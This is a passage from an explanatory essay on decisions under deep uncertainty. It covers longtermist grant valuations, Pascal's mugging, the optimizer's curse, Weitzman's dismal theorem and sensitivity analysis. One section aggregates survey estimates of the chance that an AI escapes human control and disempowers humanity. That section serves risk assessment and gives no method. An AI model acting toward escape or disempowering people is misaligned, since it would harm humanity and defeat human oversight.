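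He also varied how long the project's effect lasts. With constant risk and value, the gain rises from 0.0001 years for an effect lasting one year to 0.0047 for 50 years and 0.044 for 2,000 years. He doubts that many projects would have large effects for more than 50 years, since governments change their minds and somebody else might have done the same thing later. For example, if a campaign wins a ten-year safety law now, but another group would have won the same law in year five, the campaign adds protection in the first four years but may leave years 11 to 14 unprotected. Crediting it with ten years of safety would overstate its effect.

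The report's text gives two billion years as the highest value for effects lasting up to 50 years, but the highest value in its results table is 546,000, so the text is too high by a factor of more than 3,000. The corrected range, from 0.0001 to 546,000, still spans nearly ten orders of magnitude.

### How long the effect of a grant lasts

Tarsney's main worry is that the effects of present actions fade. Suppose a $1 million grant ensures that humanity survives the next thousand years. The benefit lasts only until something makes that success irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved to take our place. If such events happen at a rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), and the value of the grant is

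p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the reduction in the risk of extinction and V(t) is the value of civilisation in year t. In one version, humanity stays on Earth and V is constant. In the other, people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and V grows roughly with the cube of time until they have filled the galaxy. According to Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because he wants assumptions that are unfavourable to longtermism.

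The next table uses his lowest value of p and 300 million people per star. It gives the value of the grant as a multiple of the value of $1 million in cash transfers.

| Rate of nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| 0.1% | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.0004 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 111,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.04 | 158 million |
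| 1 in 100 million | 4 | 15 trillion |

If humanity settles the stars, the grant is better than cash transfers as long as the rate is below 0.0182% a year. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below about 1 in 25 million a year. Tarsney considers the first condition plausible but far from certain, and the second extremely demanding.

The break-even rate for a civilisation in space barely depends on the alternative use of the money. The version published in *Synthese*, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, compares the grant with vitamin A supplements worth 10,000 QALYs instead of cash transfers worth 3,000, which lowers the break-even rate only from 0.0182% to 0.0135%. The grant's value rises with the fourth power of 1/r over this range, so matching an alternative worth 3.3 times as much requires dividing r by only 1.35.

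Tarsney then argues that picking a single value for each input is a mistake, because nobody can be certain enough to rule out the favourable ones. He proposes some minimum probabilities:

- a 0.1% chance that humanity settles the stars
- a 0.1% chance that the rate of nullifying events is one in a million per year or lower
- a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster
- a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10²⁵ minds.

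Together, these make the $1 million grant at least 14 billion times as valuable as cash transfers. Some of the conditions are enough on their own to make the grant more valuable. With only a 0.1% chance of settling the stars, the possibility of a low rate makes it 158 times as valuable. The paper gives a multiple of 3.8 million for the possibility of 10²⁵ minds per star, but this seems to leave out the 0.1% chance of settling the stars. Including that chance lowers the multiple to about 3,700, which still favours the grant.

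Friedman and colleagues think that this treatment of uncertainty is biased toward longtermism. They also object that the model makes assumptions about the hardest part, the first thousand years, and measures how quickly effects fade only after that. People have a poor record of predicting politics and economics even ten years ahead. A grant might also increase the risk of extinction by mistake. If it has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected effect is a fiftieth of what it would be if it were certain to help.

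### Pascal's mugging

The 14 billion figure depends on all four of Tarsney's favourable conditions holding at once. If they are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 10¹⁴. The grant must then prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen, and the chance of that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The probability of the whole payoff is therefore 2 × 10⁻²⁸, far smaller than the chance that the model is wrong.

This reasoning resembles Pascal's mugging, which niplav wanted to avoid in the cryonics model. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to create 10²⁰ happy lives. Even if the listener gives the story a probability of only 1 in 10¹⁵, handing over the money creates 100,000 happy lives in expectation. If the listener still refuses, the stranger can promise more. The listener can resist only if their confidence falls at least as fast as the promise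 grows, or if they reject expected value for such cases.

Those who accept expected value reply that a small probability alone does not make something a mugging. Tarsney's probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is small because $1 million is a small share of humanity's resources. Together, 500 billion such grants would lower the risk by a full percentage point. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a billion would turn down each grant and lose the whole benefit. Under the same rule, a very careful driver whose risk was below one in a billion per trip would ignore it on every trip, even over a lifetime of driving.

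This reply deals with the first small probability but not the second. Many grants together are likely to change the risk of extinction, but they don't make it more likely that a star can support 10²⁵ minds, since that is either true for all the grants or false for all of them. For the same reason, a person can't rely on luck averaging out over many gambles if they all depend on the same improbable fact.

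Tarsney proposes a way to measure how much a decision depends on extreme outcomes. He ranks each option's possible results from worst to best, then finds how much probability must be removed from each end, in equal amounts, before the recommendation changes. With his cautious inputs, removing perhaps 10⁻¹⁸ could be enough. If a grant reduces extinction risk by 10⁻⁷ and each favourable condition is more likely than not, it might take 10⁻⁸ or more. He doesn't claim to know at what point a person should stop trusting expected value.

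In separate work, he explores a weaker rule that forbids choosing an option only if another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. When people are very uncertain about everything else in the world, this rule can still recommend many gambles with a high expected value, but it doesn't require them to accept all such gambles.

### Pulling a large estimate toward a prior

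Another response is to doubt the estimate instead of the decision rule. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that people should combine a very uncertain estimate, however carefully made, with a prior, which is what they would have believed without the estimate.

If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the combined answer is

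prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₑ²).

σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior, which measures how widely projects usually vary, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Suppose $1 million spent on a charity usually produces about 3,000 QALYs, with a standard deviation of 3,000. If an analyst estimates 6,000 for a new project, with an error of 6,000, then w is 0.2 and the combined answer is 3,600. If the estimate is 30,000 with an error of 30,000, w falls to about 0.01 and the answer is only 3,270. An estimate of 43 trillion QALYs, the equivalent of Tarsney's 14 billion, would leave the answer at almost exactly 3,000 if its error were as large as the estimate. A larger estimate can therefore change the answer less than a smaller one does if its error grows with it.

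The problem with the prior above is that it is a bell curve, which gives almost no probability to results many standard deviations from the mean. Tarsney cites a GiveWell estimate that treating children for intestinal worms does about 19 times as much good as cash transfers. This is 18 standard deviations from the prior's mean, so we would have to regard it as practically impossible. Since the prior is too narrow to allow for the estimated benefit of an ordinary health programme, it is also too narrow to be much help in evaluating efforts to reduce extinction risk.

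We can allow for larger differences by applying the bell curve to orders of magnitude instead. If the prior is centred on 3,000 QALYs with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the worm treatment is now only 1.3 standard deviations above the centre. Tarsney's estimate is 10.2 orders of magnitude above it. The next table shows the centre of the combined distribution as a multiple of the value of cash transfers.

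| Typical variation between projects | Error in the estimate | Weight on the estimate | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 5 orders of magnitude | 4% | 2.5 times |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 5 orders of magnitude | 26% | 490 times |
| 1 order of magnitude | 1 order of magnitude | 50% | 120,000 times |

The adjustment removes at least five orders of magnitude in every row, but the results now depend on two standard deviations that nobody has measured. These results are medians, and the mean in the first row is about 31 times the value of cash transfers because it gives so much weight to the upper end of the distribution.

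Someone who accepts Tarsney's calculation can also object to treating it as a measurement with an error attached, because it already averages over possible futures and gives the favourable ones low probabilities. On this view, a critic who thinks the result is too high should say which of those probabilities is wrong. This is fair, but a person may have good reason to distrust the result without knowing where the mistake is, just as they may with a clever argument for an absurd investment.

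### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes overestimation worse. Suppose ten projects are equally good, and an analyst's estimate for each is typically wrong by one order of magnitude in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 orders of magnitude too high, a factor of 35. With 100 projects, the factor will be more than 300. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs even if the individual estimates are unbiased, because the top-ranked project is usually one that the errors favoured.

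If every estimate is equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet despite the curse, although its true value will probably be lower than estimated. The ranking can change when some estimates are much less certain than others. For example, a speculative project might seem 100 times as good as cash transfers, with an error of five orders of magnitude, while a well-tested one seems three times as good, with an error of a fifth of an order of magnitude. Using the prior with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the adjusted medians are 1.2 and 2.9, so the tested project looks better.

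But a person who maximises expected value should still choose the speculative project. Its average is about 15 times the value of cash transfers, compared with 3.2 times for the tested project, because its value remains so uncertain. Almost all of that 15 comes from the prior, since an unstudied project would average 14. In this example, correcting for the optimizer's curse favours the tested project only for someone who cares more about the typical result than the average.

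### Infinite and undefined expectations

Muñoz Morán shows that the expected value of the future is finite in all of his scenarios. More generally, it is finite whenever the yearly risk settles at some level above zero and value doesn't grow exponentially forever. This holds for each level of risk separately, but averaging over many possible levels can still give an infinite result.

Suppose the risk of extinction per century is constant but unknown, and could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), and the expected number of centuries is

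1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which grows without limit. Humanity has only an even chance of surviving the first century, and is certain to die out eventually, but its expected lifespan is infinite.

A physical limit makes the answer finite again. If humanity can last no longer than the Earth's next 500 million years, its expected future is about 1,500 years. If the limit is 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out, the expected future is about 2,700 years. The choice of limit hardly matters if every year has the same value. But if value grows with the cube of time, using the later limit multiplies the expected value by about 8 × 10¹⁵, so the answer depends almost entirely on when the universe stops supporting life.

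The problem is worse if the future might be bad. Suppose that for every positive whole number n, there is a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ that the future is worth 2ⁿ, and the same probability that it is worth −2ⁿ. Each good possibility adds 1/2 to the expected value and each bad one subtracts 1/2. If we add them alternately, starting with a good one, the total switches between 1/2 and 0, but if we add two good ones for every bad one, it grows without limit. There is no basis for choosing one order over another, so the expected value is undefined and can't be used to decide what to do.

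Even if every quantity is finite, uncertainty about whether the future is good can matter more than uncertainty about its size. Muñoz Morán's scenarios all assume that the future's value is positive, and Tarsney's minimum for 10²⁵ minds per star requires that the average value of their lives is not negative. Suppose the future has a probability b of being bad, and a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good. The expected value is then the value of a good future multiplied by 1 − 2b. At b = 10%, this removes only a fifth of the value, which is tiny compared with the other uncertainties. At 49%, it removes 98%, and above 50%, preventing extinction does more harm than good in expectation over the long run, regardless of how many people the stars can support.

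Someone with no idea whether the distant future will be good or bad might set b at exactly 50%. The calculation would then include only the 280 billion QALYs of people now alive, and spending $1 million to prevent extinction would be better than cash transfers only if it reduced the risk by more than about 1 in 93 million.

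## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All six calculations multiply a probability by the value of surviving, and each has at least one input that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The table shows one such input for each case and leaves out extreme possibilities such as lives of a trillion years and stars that support 10²⁵ minds.

| Decision | Most uncertain input | Range in factors of ten | Does the advice reverse within the range? | What would steady it |
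|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to drive | Remaining years of life: 50 to 100,000 | 3.3 | Yes | A well-supported discount rate |
| Whether to leave London for a month | Risk of death: 7 to 370 micromorts | 1.7 | Yes, if leaving costs between three hours and a week | A plan to leave at an early sign |
| Whether to pay for cryonics | Years after revival: 50 to 100,000 | 3.3 | Yes, if the chance of revival is between 1 in 44,000 and 4.5% | A well-supported discount rate |
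| When to launch superintelligence | Yearly fall in the risk: 0.1% to 50% | 2.7 | Yes, if the risk starts at 50% | Letting test results set the date |
| How long to run a risky AI for growth | Curvature γ: 0.3 to 3 | 1.0 | Yes, from never stopping to stopping after 2.4 years | Evidence that AI would also lengthen life |
| Whether to spend $1 million on preventing extinction | Reduction in risk: 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | Yes, unless humanity can expect more than 25 million further years | Evidence of what a grant achieves |

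Advice can be reliable even when the estimates behind it vary widely. If humanity can expect another 500 million years, the grant is better than cash transfers at every estimate of its effect, although those estimates differ by nearly seven orders of magnitude. But a narrow range can also reverse the advice, as doubling the annual extinction risk did in Jones's running-time model.

### Paying to avoid a risk and staking a life

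Lifespan can reverse the advice about driving and cryonics. It is just as uncertain in the decision about superintelligence but matters much less there, because people give up different things in each case.

A driver gives up money or convenience to avoid a small chance of death, and the most they should give up doubles if their remaining years double. The same is true of someone who leaves London. Cryonics differs in that customers pay for a small chance of gaining years, but the most they should pay still rises in proportion to lifespan.

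Launching superintelligence risks the life people already have. If they would live L₀ years without it and L years after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − L₀/L, which can't exceed 100%. A 1% increase in L always raises the payment a driver should accept by 1%. If L₀ is 40, the same increase raises the acceptable risk of a launch by only 0.03 percentage points when L is 1,400 years, and by almost nothing when L is 100,000.

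Suppose someone offers a person $1,000 to take on one micromort. The person should accept if they have 1,400 years left, because the micromort costs them $485, but refuse if they have 100,000 years left, because it costs them $34,600. Now suppose a person with 40 years left can take a treatment that is equally likely to kill them immediately or extend their remaining life to one of those lengths. They should take it in either case, because the treatment raises their life expectancy as long as success gives them more than 80 years.

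As with Bostrom's launch, lifespan matters again if the chance of success is small. At a 1% chance, the treatment is worth taking for a lifespan of 100,000 years but not for one of 1,400.

The payoff from Jones's gamble on growth also levels off if γ is 2 or 3, because extra consumption then adds so little utility. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends more on γ than on how rich AI would make people, but γ matters less if AI also lengthens life.

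### Multiplying uncertain inputs

Suppose a calculation multiplies three independent inputs, and each has a 90% range that covers a factor of 100. The product of the three highest values in those ranges is a million times the product of the three lowest. But there is only a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three inputs fall in their lowest 5%, so that millionfold range exaggerates the uncertainty.

If the inputs are log-normal, like the lifespans in niplav's simulation, the width of the product's 90% range is

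√(2² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.5 orders of magnitude,

or a factor of about 2,900. Independent errors partly cancel. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the range widens to 4.9 orders of magnitude, and if they all move together it reaches the full six. Correlation is likely when one person guesses all the inputs, since an optimist may be too optimistic about each of them.

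A log-normal quantity also has a mean (the ordinary average) well above its median, the value it has an even chance of exceeding:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A standard deviation of one factor of ten corresponds to σ = 2.3.

| Standard deviation | Mean divided by median | Chance of exceeding the mean | Share of the mean from the highest 1% of values |
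|---|---|---|---|
| Half a factor of ten | 1.9 | 28% | 12% |
| One factor of ten | 14 | 12.5% | 49% |
| Two factors of ten | 40,000 | 1.1% | 99% |

When the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, the mean gives almost no information about a typical outcome. It depends on the size and probability of the highest 1% of values, for which there is usually the least evidence.

This makes it important to know whether someone's best guess is a median or a mean. In the example with three inputs, each mean is about 2.7 times its median. Multiplying the medians gives the median of the product, while multiplying the means gives an answer 19 times as high. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore report very different results without either making an arithmetic mistake.

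### Averaging over an uncertain death risk

Uncertainty about the annual death risk raises life expectancy in a similar way. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk after a technological transformation will be 0.1% or 0.01%. The average life would be 1,000 years at the higher risk and 10,000 years at the lower one, so life expectancy is 5,500 years. A known risk of 0.055%, the average of the two, would give a life expectancy of only about 1,800 years.

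The second method is wrong because the average risk doesn't stay at 0.055%. People are more likely to survive long if they face the lower risk. After 1,000 years, a survivor has a 71% chance of being in the safer world, and the average risk for survivors has fallen to 0.036%. It keeps falling, even though the risk within each world is constant.

A driver who made the mistake would pay only a third of what they should for safety. For someone with 40 years left who is deciding whether to risk them for the longer life, the mistake would only lower the highest acceptable risk from 99.3% to 97.8%. With a 3% discount rate, both methods give about 32.7 discounted years.

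As with an uncertain discount rate, a small chance that the annual death risk is very low can account for most of life expectancy. If there is a 99% chance that the annual risk is 0.1% and a 1% chance that it is one in a million, life expectancy is 10,990 years, of which 10,000 come from the 1% chance.

### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

The same mathematics changes how we should interpret the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Many people expect the Milky Way to contain other civilisations because it has so many stars, and the conflict between that expectation and the lack of evidence is called the Fermi paradox. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation remains detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor.

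Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show what this leaves out with a simpler example. The chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion, or an expected 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. If that chance were known exactly, the probability of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

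The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But the median in the second version is only about nine. A few combinations produce enormous numbers of civilisations and keep the mean high, while many others produce none.

The three researchers then apply the method to the Drake equation. Picking each factor at random from published estimates gives a mean of 53 million civilisations, a median of 100, and a 30% chance that the expected number is below one. With their own ranges for the factors, the mean is 27 million, the median is 0.32, and the chance rises to 52%.

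Most of the uncertainty in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" comes from how often life begins. The paper gives this rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and a median of one event per habitable planet, chosen to make its conclusion harder to reach. Even with the most optimistic published values for all the other factors, there is a 41% chance that the expected number of civilizations is below one. But nobody has measured that spread, and someone who could rule out most of it would get a different answer.

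New evidence can change the mean much more than the median. Finding no civilisation around 1,000 stars lowers the mean from 27 million to 2.5 million, but the median only from 0.32 to 0.19. If we also assume that long-lived civilisations would have spread through the galaxy, the absence of any settlers here lowers the mean from 27 million to 0.072. This drop of more than eight orders of magnitude occurs because the observation rules out the highest possibilities.

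### Five risks from one survey

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) applies this method to the chance that an AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Its author surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps from a model by Joe Carlsmith, assuming that someone has already invented AGI. One step is that safe systems are initially much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Another is that an AI with the power to do great damage then disempowers nearly all of humanity.

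The author averaged the answers for each step and multiplied the results, which gave 18.7%. He then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the simulated risks were below 3%. The headline result, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds of all the simulated risks, the method Samotsvety used to combine forecasts about London.

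The same survey supports several other answers.

| How to combine the answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the ordinary average | 17.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the ordinary average | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
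| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

The fall from 9.65% to 1.6% comes entirely from switching to a different kind of average, not from simulating the uncertainty. If the steps are independent, multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers to each step gives about 9.7%, which differs from the simulation's average only because of missing answers and sampling error.

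Mixing answers from different people also lowers the result. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each step 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we pick one of their answers at random at each step, the average is only 2.6%. This would make sense if each person's errors at different steps were unrelated. But if one of them has a better understanding of AI, mixing their answers describes a view that neither holds.

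Readers objected that a geometric mean is the wrong number to bet on. In one example, a player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is then worth $5 on average, so the player should take it. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance, so a player who relied on it would refuse the bet.

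Defenders of the geometric mean point out that it has outperformed the ordinary average in large tests of combined forecasts. That is a good reason to use it to combine several people's opinions about one event, but not to use it again on possible worlds after choosing a probability for each. The test results also don't single out 1.6%, since applying the geometric mean to each step gives 18.7% and applying it to each person's overall estimate gives 2.3%.

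The author argued that no single number is enough, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies. He recommended spending more to find out which one we live in. This is a good use of the full range of results, but people have to make some decisions before they find out, and for those they need the average probability.

The choice between a mean and a median is different when the uncertain quantity is a lifespan. Someone may value a life of 10,000 years less than ten times as much as one of 1,000 years. With Bostrom's curve for the diminishing value of years, an uncertain log-normal lifespan is worth as much as a certain life of

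median × e^((1 − γ)σ²/2) years.

An uncertain lifespan is worth its mean in certain years if every year counts equally (γ = 0), and its median if γ = 1. If the median is 1,000 years and the standard deviation is one factor of ten, it is worth 14,000 certain years at γ = 0, 7,100 at γ = 0.26, and 1,000 at γ = 1. A person can therefore have a good reason to use the median for years of life, although γ = 1 would also make them refuse any gamble with a risk of immediate death. This reason doesn't apply to the probability of catastrophe, because two policies that lead to the same outcomes with the same average probabilities have equal expected values, however uncertain those probabilities are.

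### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In some models, the mean has no finite value until someone chooses a limit. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved such a result, which he called the dismal theorem. He was concerned with warming so severe that it might destroy civilisation. For illustration, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, figures he described as "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

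His model calculates how much consumption people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, an extra future unit is worth C^(−γ), so it becomes extremely valuable when people have almost nothing. If Y is the logarithm of C, the amount people should give up is proportional to the average of e^(−γY).

If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average is finite:

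e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2).

But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks similar near the centre but gives extreme outcomes much more weight. As Y falls, the probability shrinks too slowly to offset the exponential growth of e^(−γY). The average is then infinite for any finite number of observations.

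Weitzman makes the expected value finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. He bases it on the value of avoiding a catastrophe, which is like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation or even all life on Earth. If that value is λ times a person's annual consumption and γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. A λ of 100 puts the minimum at about 1% of today's consumption, where an extra unit is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. A λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%, where an extra unit is worth about a million times as much. The expected value grows without limit as λ rises, and nobody knows what λ should be.

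The minimum has the same effect as niplav's limit on lifespan in the cryonics model, since whoever sets it determines much of the answer. In another paper, Weitzman points out that a tiny chance that the right discount rate is close to zero can also make expected losses very large, much as Gooen found for an individual's future.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. He examined those conditions in more detail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One is that the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with those preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^(1,000,000). No society behaves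 like this, so he thought it more realistic to treat the loss of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

The theorem also requires extreme losses to be likely enough. Nordhaus used temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12 °C of warming. That limit would rule out the infinite result in a model where temperature is the only source of unlimited damage. But it doesn't limit the damage from a given amount of warming, which Weitzman also considered uncertain.

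Nordhaus then looked at falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its earlier level is proportional to c^a, a larger exponent a means extreme falls are rarer. He estimated an exponent of 4.2 for all disasters in his sample, but only about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative value, he calculated that γ would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which he considered unusually high.

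That threshold appears to be too high by one. The average of c^(−γ) is infinite when γ is at least a, so with an exponent of 3 it becomes infinite once γ reaches 3. At the γ of 2 that Weitzman uses, the average is finite, but only by a small margin for the most severe disasters. The lower exponent is based on very little evidence, since all the most extreme observations come from Liberia. Nordhaus concluded that there was "no loaded gun", and the data support him at γ = 2, though less strongly than he suggests.

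His most useful reply for decision-making is that an infinite expected loss may not affect the choice between policies. If nobody can prevent the worst asteroid collisions, they cause the same loss under every policy. A comparison of policies should include only the losses that a policy can change.

He also suggests a test, using the example of how far from a fault people should build. Planners could first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance, then lower the threshold to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance stops changing much, they can stop lowering the threshold. If it keeps growing, say from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the rarest earthquakes determine the answer.

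The same test gives different results for a payment and a gamble with one's life. Suppose everyone lives at least 40 more years after a successful transformation, and the chance of living more than x years is 40/x. If we count no life as longer than 1,400 years, the average is 182 years. It rises to 353 with a limit of 100,000 years and to 998 with a limit of a trillion. At $346,000 a year, avoiding one micromort is worth $63, $122 or $345 under these limits, and the amount keeps rising as the limit does. But at all three limits, someone with 40 years left should accept a gamble with equal chances of death and this longer life, because the average longer life is more than 80 years.

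## Finding out which input decides the answer

Zerner's estimate of the value of life is a good example for comparing methods of sensitivity analysis because it has only four uncertain inputs, few enough to follow by hand. The central values below are from his revised estimate. The highest lifespan and value per year come from possibilities that *How much should we value life?* mentions but does not adopt: a 1 in 1,000 chance of living 10 billion years, and a future 100 times as good as the present.

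| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the transformation | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that it is good | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Years of life afterwards | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Value per year | $200,000 | $500,000 | $20 million |

Multiplying the four inputs gives the value of life, and dividing that value by 100 million gives the cost of a mile's risk, which is $120 at the central values. Suppose a mile of driving is worth $1 to someone after petrol and other expenses. They should drive if the risk costs less than $1 a mile, and otherwise stay at home.

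### Break-even values

To find a break-even value, we set the cost equal to the threshold and solve for one input. With a 24% chance of a good long life and $500,000 a year, the break-even lifespan is

$100,000,000/(0.24 × $500,000) ≈ 833 years.

Driving costs more than $1 a mile for anyone who would live longer than the threshold. Using the threshold doesn't require assigning probabilities to lifespans, so people who disagree about how long they will live can still reach the same decision. Someone who expects to live 1,400 years and someone who expects to live 100,000 should both stay at home.

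NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's National Health Service, calls this a switching value (NICE, 2022). In its manual, last updated in March 2026, NICE asks analysts to show how far the switching value lies from the current best estimate. In this example the distance is the same for every input, because the inputs are multiplied together and any one of them would have to be 120 times lower to bring $120 down to $1. The chance of reaching the transformation would have to fall from 60% to 0.5%, or the value per year from $500,000 to about $4,200.

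The advice would reverse at a lifespan of 833 years, which is just below the plausible range, or at a 0.5% chance of reaching the transformation, which is a twentieth of the lowest plausible value. Lifespan is therefore the input most likely to reverse the advice by itself.

A break-even value also depends on the inputs held fixed. If the chance of a good long life is 1% instead of 24%, the break-even lifespan is 20,000 years. NICE advises against the method for an input that is highly correlated with other influential inputs, because those would change along with it.

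### One input at a time

Analysts often move each input to the ends of its range while keeping the others at their central values. They draw the results as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, which gives the tornado chart its name. The guidelines of Australia's drug-subsidy committee, PBAC's *Uncertainty analysis*, require one. For driving, the bars would run between these values:

| Input changed | Cost of a mile at its low value | Cost of a mile at its high value |
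|---|---|---|
| Years of life afterwards | $1.20 | $12,000 |
| Value per year | $48 | $4,800 |
| Chance of reaching the transformation | $20 | $180 |
| Chance that it is good | $30 | $180 |

The chart shows at a glance that lifespan has the largest effect. It should use a logarithmic scale, which gives each factor of ten the same space. On an ordinary dollar scale, $1.20 and $48 would be almost indistinguishable, although the decision depends on the low end of the bars.

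The ranges have to reflect how uncertain each input is. *Cost–benefit analysis of an organized community-based multi-cancer screening program in Bangladesh* varies every uncertain input by 20% in each direction. If we did that here, all four bars would run from $96 to $144, and a lifespan nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand would look no more important than the chance of a good outcome.

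Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that testing each input at only two values also hides the shape of the relationship. A bar for Bostrom's highest acceptable risk would run from 33% at a lifespan of 60 years to 99.96% at 100,000 years, but it wouldn't show that most of the rise comes before 400 years.

The method's most serious fault is that it misses the effect of changing several inputs together. A lifespan of 1,000 years combined with a value of $200,000 a year gives a cost of $0.48, and setting all four inputs to their low values gives $0.02. Every cost in the table is above $1, so someone who relied on the table alone would wrongly conclude that no plausible error could make driving worthwhile.

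The choice of central values can also hide this. If we use 1,400 years as the central lifespan, a mile costs $1.68. Reducing either probability to 10%, or the value per year to $200,000, now makes driving worthwhile. Lifespan still has the longest bar, but it is the only input that can't reverse the advice on its own, even when reduced to 1,000 years.

Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), by Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, illustrates this with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs. Changing one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. The equivalent sphere fills 31% of the space with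 four inputs and only 0.25% with ten. Even within the sphere, the method tests only points along one line through the centre for each input.

Changing one input at a time is enough if the model is linear, because the effect of each input then doesn't depend on the others. Saltelli and colleagues examined 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7% of them. Yet 34% of the papers changed one input at a time. Another 41% varied inputs together, and the rest either used an unclear method or contained no sensitivity analysis.

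*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (Saltelli, UABDivulga, 2016) summarises an earlier count with a much worse figure, in which about 96% of analyses in 2014 did not vary inputs together. That count relied on searching papers for the names of known methods, so it probably missed authors who used simpler ones, such as plotting the result against each input. The later review is better evidence because its authors read the papers, and they still found the faulty method in a third of highly cited work.

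### A grid of two inputs

A grid shows the result for every combination of values of two inputs. The two probabilities affect the cost of driving only through their product, so that product can be one axis of the grid. Every cell uses a value per year of $500,000.

| Chance of a good long life | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 10 million years | Break-even lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
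| 1% | $0.05 | $0.50 | $5 | $500 | 20,000 years |
| 5% | $0.25 | $2.50 | $25 | $2,500 | 4,000 years |
| 24% | $1.20 | $12 | $120 | $12,000 | 833 years |
| 54% | $2.70 | $27 | $270 | $27,000 | 370 years |

Driving is worthwhile in three of the grid's sixteen combinations, none of which appear in the one-at-a-time table. Someone who estimates the survival odds to be five times lower has to assume a lifespan five times longer to reach the same conclusion.

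However, three out of sixteen is not a probability, because each cell counts equally no matter how likely it is. Adding a column for a billion years would make driving look worse without any new evidence. The grid also holds the value per year fixed. At $20 million a year, all sixteen costs would be 40 times higher and driving would never be worthwhile.

Making a grid for each pair of inputs soon becomes impractical, because four inputs form six pairs and ten inputs form 45. Testing every combination of ten values per input would take 10,000 calculations for four inputs and 10 billion for ten.

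### Monte Carlo simulation

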